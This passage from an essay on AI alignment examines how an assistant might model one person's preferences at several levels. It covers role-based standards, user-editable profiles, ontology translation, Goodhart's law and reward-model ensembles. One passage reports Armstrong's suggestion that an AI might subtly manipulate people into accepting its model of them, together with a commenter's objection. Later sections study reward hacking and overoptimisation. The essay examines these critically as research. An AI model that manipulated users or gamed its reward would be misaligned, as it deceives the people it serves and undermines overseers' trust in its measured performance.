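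The awkward coffee cups suggest that the influence need not be obvious. Wegner and colleagues thought their procedure might help with bad habits. They thought that telling heavy smokers they are killing themselves rarely works because smoking already has a settled meaning for them, but that someone focused on the details might accept a new one. A system could use the same method to make a person easier to model. It could ask Maya to log every sip, suggest that she drinks coffee only for the caffeine, and then record that she wants to be treated as a body short of caffeine.

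Armstrong's agenda includes safeguards against this. The short questions limit how far the system can lead someone, and he cites ways of removing a system's incentive to influence what it learns. But he predicted that if an AI told people "this is what you really prefer", they would almost inevitably answer "no". He suggested involving them in the construction and said that, if the result seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter asked why the AI should not let people object and change the result. People who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and might rebel more.

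The commenter's argument is stronger. If a system is allowed to change people until they accept its model, their acceptance is no longer evidence that the model suits them. But forbidding all influence is impossible, because even a neutral question affects the answer. A workable rule would have to distinguish influence that a person would accept if she knew about it from influence that works only while she is unaware of it, which again requires a judgement about her meta-preferences.

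### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that matching a person's preferences is no longer a clear aim once those preferences change or conflict between contexts. Instead, a system should meet standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate them. The standards for a narrow system would be criteria for its particular task, while those for a general-purpose assistant would come from an ideal of what a good assistant does.

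Professions already work this way to some extent. A pharmacist doesn't need a theory of a customer's true self to know that she should mention a dangerous drug interaction and keep the prescription private. An assistant could follow similar standards with Maya by telling her that the café is shut, offering an alternative and keeping her midnight remarks private. It would not secretly replace her coffee with decaf, even if its best model of her implied that it should.

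These standards would make the choice of level less urgent but would not eliminate it. A good assistant brings people what they want, within limits, so it still needs a model of Maya whenever those limits leave more than one option open. An assistant instructed to "offer an alternative" must decide whether to mention tea or a caffeine tablet. Armstrong argued in his interview that any approach that reaches full alignment will have to solve most of the problems on his list, directly or indirectly. That claim seems too strong for an assistant with a narrow role and a person to consult, but it becomes more plausible as the assistant takes on decisions that nobody reviews.

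Negotiation also raises the question of whose judgement counts. An employer, a health insurer and Maya might each accept a different standard for an assistant that controls her coffee supply. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours agreements that respect people as individuals over adding up everyone's preferences. Even so, a standard that suits most users may be a poor fit for someone with unusual habits, who will want a way to say so.

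### Correcting the model by hand

Several recent projects let people inspect and change a system's model of them. The simplest method is to write the model in ordinary language. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studies film and travel recommenders that keep a written profile of each user. A user can delete a dislike that the system inferred wrongly, or add an interest in horror films.

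In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) went further and let people edit a model with four levels. Their system, Tempo, takes screenshots of someone's computer and uses a language model to sort what they show. *Operations* are events such as a click or a search. *Actions* group operations with a common intent, and *activities* group actions that recur for the same motive. *Strivings*, at the top, are long-term pursuits that continue across many activities. For the first author, Tempo grouped classical music videos, food orders, election news and research into health monitoring as managing homesickness, and linked that activity to a striving to keep up family and cultural ties while living abroad.

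Users can rewrite a striving or activity, move an activity to another striving, merge entries, or remove them. Tempo treats each edit as a constraint on its later inferences. For example, Tempo had classified the author's messages about ethics approval and paper logistics as building a professional network. After the author removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to research.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the strivings from −3 to +3. The researchers compared the full system with one that lacked the users' answers to twelve background questions, and with another that also lacked the lower levels and inferred strivings straight from the screenshots. All three were about equally accurate, with 79 or 80 per cent of strivings rated at least 1. They differed in whether people recognised their own priorities. Users rated 87 per cent of the full system's strivings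 positively on this, compared with 73 per cent for the version that lacked only the background answers. Users also rated whether a whole set of strivings reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do. The version with levels but no background answers averaged 0.79, and the version with neither averaged 0.07.

This is useful evidence for Steiner's proposal, because people could tell apart models that were equally faithful to their behaviour. The levels also helped with editing. Ninety-three per cent of participants thought the layered view adequately showed how Tempo had reached its conclusions, compared with 43 per cent for a view that linked strivings directly to screenshots. However, the two views contained different strivings, which may explain some of the difference.

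The study also found limits that more accurate inference would not remove. Several participants accepted a striving without looking at the evidence because it was flattering or felt right. One could tell that a striving was wrong but did not know the real goal, and wanted Tempo to offer a few alternatives. Because Tempo was recording their screens, one participant worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so the system was modelling people partly as they wished to appear. All the participants were comfortable with AI tools and willing to be recorded, and the study lasted one week, which is too short to show whether the strivings last.

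People also differ in what they want to control. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed people what a language model had inferred about them from their ChatGPT histories. Depending on the inference, they wanted to prevent it, correct it, or restrict where the information could go. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three participants discussed a profile of how they liked an AI system to ask for their input. All three wanted a single default profile that they could adjust for particular tasks.

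Editing a description may not change how a system behaves. Steiner has pointed out that language models are good at stating meta-preferences, but that it is hard to make one re-evaluate how it models a person by telling it how that person wants to be modelled. To address this, *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes Latent Mirror, a tool that would let users inspect and directly alter a model's internal representation of them, for example by suppressing an assumption about their habits. For now this is a design for future systems, and it depends on researchers being able to identify those representations reliably.

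Even a perfect editing tool would need a rule for how long a correction lasts. Tempo never changes an entry that a user has edited unless the user asks it to. If Maya relabelled her coffee as a bad habit at midnight, Tempo would keep that label until she changed it back, which she might well do at three the next afternoon.

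## Acting when the models disagree

Maya's label at midnight and her order the next afternoon both concern a cup of coffee, but models at different levels may not even describe the same things. A physiological model of Maya may contain caffeine, blood and nerve cells but no cups, deadlines or colleagues, so an assistant can't use it to look up how much she wants to finish her report. The assistant has to work out what each model's preferences are about before it can weigh them against each other.

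### Gyms, ghosts and depression

In *The AI is the model*, Steiner says that abstraction is contagious and gives the example of a trip to the gym. Suppose an AI system predicts the world best by modelling it as atoms. Steiner calls this model the system's *native ontology*. An ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing, and this one doesn't include gyms. To represent the fact that Charlie wants to go to the gym, the system needs a more abstract model that contains Charlie as an agent. It then also needs abstract versions of "go" and "gym", because his desire is about those, not any particular arrangement of atoms.

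The system might try to do the translation once and store the result as a utility function over the atoms. Steiner thinks this may be possible in principle, but the function would have to rate whole histories of the world, because people care about how long things last and how they change. It would be too large to build or use. The planner would have to keep using the abstract model, and the planner and model would become hard to separate, especially if developers trained them together. He concludes that developers shouldn't expect a separate "human values" component that they can plug into a planner. The argument applies most strongly to a system that makes very broad plans, since an assistant choosing between a tea and a caffeine tablet has only a few outcomes to translate.

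Wentworth describes a related obstacle in *The Pointers Problem*. A *latent variable* is something that a model infers rather than observes directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Most of what people care about is latent, and they care about the thing itself, not their estimate of it. Suppose someone ranks possible worlds using pictures from an AI system. In one world a genocide is taking place, but the pictures don't show it, so she misses it. In another she sees mass graves in a news photograph and ranks that world low. The system may learn from her rankings that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

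The system should therefore aim at the real thing the person cares about, but that thing may not exist, as when she cares about the happiness of ghosts. The system may then predict poorly if it plans with her model of the world, but its own model may not include what she cares about.

A preference about ghosts may not simply lapse when there are no ghosts, as Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explains in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Suppose a woman has always explained honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she could keep these values without the explanation, drop them all, or try to work out which ones she would have held anyway. A system might predict which of these she would do, but she might not trust her own first reaction.

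Demski's other example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. Imagine that people could think of it only as a single condition, while an AI system represented only the linked symptoms. The system could treat people better than they could treat themselves, but its model wouldn't include depression as something to reduce. The system shouldn't just persuade people that they are cured, or use their cruder model instead of its own.

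Wentworth suggests looking for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that even the best translation may be bad, and would rather start from what the person herself would accept. A patient can trust a psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed she is without understanding the theory behind it. Similarly, Maya might trust a physiological model's estimate of her alertness over her own. This approach requires no shared vocabulary, but it works only where she has good grounds for that trust.

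### Translating between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) works through a small case in which translation succeeds. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

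De Blanc's method looks for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction. Ideally, translating a position into the other model, predicting the effect of a move there and translating back gives the same answer as predicting it directly. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. In the new model, the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. This case is easy because both models have the same moves and sensors. The method is also impractical for large models.

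Some translations work in only one direction. Suppose a coffee contains 100 milligrams of caffeine and a tea 50. Then:

caffeine = 100 × coffees + 50 × teas

A rule like this converts one model's features into another's by multiplying and adding. Lang and Forré call it a *linear ontology translation*. If every 100 milligrams of caffeine is worth 3 to Maya, the rule makes a coffee worth 3 and a tea 1.5. But you can't run it backwards, because 100 milligrams could come from one coffee or two teas. A model that contains only caffeine also can't represent a preference for coffee over tea when the amount of caffeine is equal.

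Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when someone can be sure that a concept will translate. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. Each person's variables account for the whole connection between the two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variables determine hers, whichever ones he uses. She has it exactly when hers meets two conditions:

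- *Mediation*: once we know the variable, one part of the world tells us nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give almost no further information about those of a distant one. Redundancy is necessary because Alice's variable must be readable from whichever variable Bob uses, and he could use either the first or the second part of the world itself.

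Maya's alertness might pass this test. If either of two hours of her typing is enough to tell how alert she is, and her alertness explains everything the two hours have in common, then any model that explains what they have in common must contain her alertness in some form, even one that describes only nerve cells. Her wish to be a good colleague would probably fail, because an hour of typing reveals little about it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a variable that passes doesn't always exist. Their result allows for small errors in the conditions, but it is about translating concepts and doesn't show how much anyone values them.

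The models' values are also on different scales. Earlier, a goal-directed model valued Maya's coffee at 11, and a physiological model gave it a reward of 16. The first number is relative to a report worth 100, and the second measures a fall in squared distance from a set point. Neither model includes a way to convert between the scales, and Maya's choices don't provide one, because rescaling a model's values leaves its ranking of drinks unchanged. In *Goodhart*, Steiner lists comparing preferences across ontologies as one of his unsolved problems.

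### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general effect, in which optimisation breaks down the relationship between a goal and its proxy. Usually, a person has true values and a system pursues something that only resembles them. The burning boat in CoastRunners fits this form well, because its designers knew they wanted it to finish the race.

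Steiner calls this *Absolute Goodhart* and thinks it misdescribes harder cases, because he denies that people have a single set of true values. In his alternative, *Relative Goodhart*, the proxy is one reasonable model of a person, and it is compared with the other reasonable models of that person. A system that pushes the score under one model very high may produce a situation that scores terribly under the others or can't be scored under them at all.

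With the relative form, we can measure the gap by checking where two models of Maya diverge, whereas nobody has her true values to compare with a model. But the relative form can't detect an error that every model shares. If no model of Maya includes her allergy to a new sweetener, they may all highly rate a drink that makes her ill. We would ordinarily say that the models were wrong about what is good for her, and the absolute form still describes plain mistakes like this one better.

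Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when concepts that go together in familiar circumstances stop doing so in new ones. His slides *“Generalised” models* begin with a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Those loyalties were compatible then, but the break-up of Yugoslavia would have forced him to choose between them. Armstrong treats Goodhart's law as a case of splintering, in which the measure no longer matches the desired behaviour. He proposes that a system should become conservative when its models splinter.

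### Four ways to drive two models apart

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, each of which can also separate a goal-directed model of Maya from a physiological one.

In the *regressional* case, choosing the option with the highest score also selects for whatever happened to inflate that score. Suppose each model's rating of a drink is the sum of a part that both models share and a part of its own, all following bell curves of equal width. If the goal-directed model rates a drink 4 points above average, the physiological model will on average rate it only 2 points above. If the assistant chooses by the physiological model instead, the goal-directed model's rating will fall short in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is mild, however, because a higher score on one model still predicts a higher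 score on the other.

The *extremal* case is worse. Suppose the goal-directed model comes from days when Maya drank at most one cup, and it values coffee at 8 points a cup. The physiological model includes side effects and values *n* cups at 10*n* − 2*n*² points. For half a cup the models give 4 and 4.5, and for one cup they both give 8. For six cups they give 48 and −12. Leaving out side effects makes little difference in the range the goal-directed model came from, but at six cups it changes the result from negative to positive. The relationship can also change abruptly, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

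The *causal* case arises when someone intervenes on a measure instead of observing it. A shortage of caffeine gives Maya a headache and makes her drowsy, so a model on which she wants to be free of headaches and one on which she wants to be alert agree about coffee. They disagree about a painkiller, which removes the headache but leaves her drowsy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills in one area that they change the wind speeds the plan relied on.

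In the *adversarial* case, somebody else exploits the choice of model. If a café learned that Maya's assistant buys whichever drink the physiological model rates highest, it could add extra caffeine to all its drinks. The physiological score would rise while the goal-directed model predicted a sleepless night. In a well-known story of this kind, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Comparing several models makes the assistant harder to exploit, but a café that knew how it combined them could still design drinks to score well.

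### The strange meal

Steiner gives an example of how combining models can go wrong. An assistant has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten rate an ordinary meal 7.

| Rule for combining the models | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
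| Minimum | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus half the variance | −44,718 | 7 | Ordinary |

Averaging would be right if the models disagreed about a fact. Suppose they differ over whether the diner is allergic to a dish. Nine assume that she isn't and rate it 8, while the tenth assumes that she is and rates it −1,000. If each model is equally likely to be true, the mean of −92.8 is the expected value of serving the dish and correctly rules it out. The median is 8, so an assistant that used it would serve the dish instead of the ordinary meal.

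One of those models is true, and an allergy test would show which. Steiner thinks acceptable models of what a person wants are different, because no discovery would show that one of them had been right. On his view, the rating of 1,000 doesn't mean that the diner has a one in ten chance of getting something worth that much. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models because he thinks people have a meta-preference for situations in which the reasonable models of their preferences agree.

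This removes the usual argument for averaging but doesn't show that averaging is wrong. Armstrong adds up weighted preferences even though he thinks the resulting utility function is constructed rather than discovered, and someone might choose averaging as a fair way to share influence among models. The better objection is that a model can dominate an average just because its ratings are large numbers. If we divide all the tenth model's ratings by 1,000, its ranking of the meals stays the same, but its ratings become 1 for the strange meal and 0.007 for the ordinary one. The means become 1.9 and 6.3, so averaging now picks the ordinary meal.

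The same change reverses the minimum rule, which now picks the strange meal by 1 to 0.007, so caution doesn't remove the need for a common scale. The variance penalty can also reject a meal that every model ranks above the ordinary one. If nine models rate a third meal 8 and the tenth rates it 1,000, the penalty rejects it because the ratings are so spread out. A rule of choosing an option only when every model ranks it higher would accept the third meal and needs no common scale. But like Bernheim and Rangel's relation, it often gives no answer, including for the strange meal.

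Most real decisions involve both kinds of disagreement. An assistant can average over the facts within each model and then be more careful in combining the models. The earlier figures for Maya's drinks already include the chances of finishing the report and sleeping well, and they share a scale. This is how three models of her compare:

| Model of Maya | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Her afternoon priorities and the drinks' real effects | 11 | 12 |
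| Her midnight priorities and the drinks' real effects | −1 | 8 |
| Her afternoon priorities and her own beliefs about the drinks | 23 | 16 |
| **Mean** | 11 | 12 |
| **Median** | 11 | 12 |
| **Minimum** | −1 | 8 |

All three rules favour tea, even though one model favours coffee. The choice of rule matters much more when the models disagree wildly, as they do about the strange meal.

Steiner uses disagreement between models to mark a model's domain of validity. A model can also come with a stated domain, such as a warning not to use Newtonian mechanics for anything faster than a tenth of the speed of light. For preferences, he suggests comparing many similar models and trusting them less as they diverge.

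### Ensembles of reward models

Machine learning researchers have tested some of these rules on language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. Past a certain point in this training, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models.

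Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, varying only the models' random starting points and the order of the data. In some tests they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preferences, because human raters disagree about that often.

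In one experiment, researchers generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with a single small reward model, the ensembles improved the final result by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance between the scores did not. When the researchers instead trained the language model on the scores, those last two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

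Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into a reward model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. On familiar data, the 25 had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when picking the best of 16 new answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Training a language model to score highly on one reward model increased the disagreement.

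Steiner describes this pattern, in which models agree on familiar cases but diverge under optimisation. Ensembles of five models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with the same pretraining, and both beat single models. However, some faults remained because every member shared them. For example, language models trained to write accurate summaries made them too short, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock formats.

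Eisenstein and colleagues also ran into a smaller version of the scale problem. A comparison between two answers to a prompt reveals only the difference between their scores, so each reward model could add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for that prompt, which would make medians and minimums across the models meaningless. They fixed this by training the models to keep each pair of scores centred near zero. That works when every model rates the same answers, but it wouldn't provide an exchange rate between deadlines and caffeine.

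*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on a language model's original outputs, the gains from optimising against that reward model carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly adding reward models to an ensemble and averaging them closes the gap. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ between members. If every member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five members has an error variance of 0.6, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5.

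*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies ensembles through this kind of covariance, but doesn't treat it as a complete account of what an optimiser can exploit. It also cites a 2022 result from Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that using an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to ask people about worked no better than choosing them at random. An assistant that asks Maya a question whenever its models disagree may therefore gain less than one would hope, at least if the models are very similar.

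Using a more varied set of models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems. The reward for each solution was how confident four evaluator models from different developers were, on average, that it was right. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average confidence kept rising. This is strong evidence against relying on a simple average of different models. However, one of the four evaluators was the model being trained, and the result doesn't show whether using the lowest of the four confidence scores would have worked better.

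None of these experiments combined models at different levels of description. Every model in an ensemble rated pieces of text and estimated the same quantity. The experiments also had an agreed standard, such as the large reward model or the correct answer to a sum, so they tested the absolute form of Goodhart's law. They support cautious rules as protection against estimation errors, but they don't show that taking the minimum is a good way to settle a conflict between Maya's deadline and her body, where no larger model can provide the correct answer.

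### The price of caution

Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative, and the problem grows with the number of models. Suppose each model independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good option. With ten models, at least one will reject it 40 per cent of the time, and with a hundred, 99 per cent. If each of the ten thousand or so models that Steiner imagines had a veto, an assistant could hardly do anything.

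Caution also favours familiar options. A reader commenting on *Goodhart* pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. Steiner accepts that avoiding large effects could seriously hinder anyone with ambitious plans. But he wouldn't trust his own judgement of situations that someone had chosen because they make his judgement strange, and he would want an AI system to recognise and avoid such situations.

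The reader's objection is strongest against a system that avoids novelty. Models can agree about an option even when it is new. If a tea shop opens next to the closed café, no model of Maya has any data on it, but all of them can predict that its tea will be good enough for her. The language model experiments suggest that the difference between novelty and disagreement matters a good deal, since an ensemble needed only a twentieth of the penalty for unfamiliar behaviour that a single reward model needed. A system that checks for disagreement can therefore move further from its data than one that checks only for novelty.

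However, agreement is weaker evidence in unfamiliar situations, because the models are more likely to miss the same thing there. Suppose a company sells a tablet advertised as giving alertness with no lost sleep. The goal-directed model rates it highly because Maya would finish her report and rest, and the physiological model does so because her caffeine shortage would disappear. Neither model includes the tablet's effects after a month of daily use, so their agreement is no evidence about those effects. The assistant could mention the tablet to Maya and explain that nobody knows these effects yet, but it shouldn't order a year's supply just because both models favour it.
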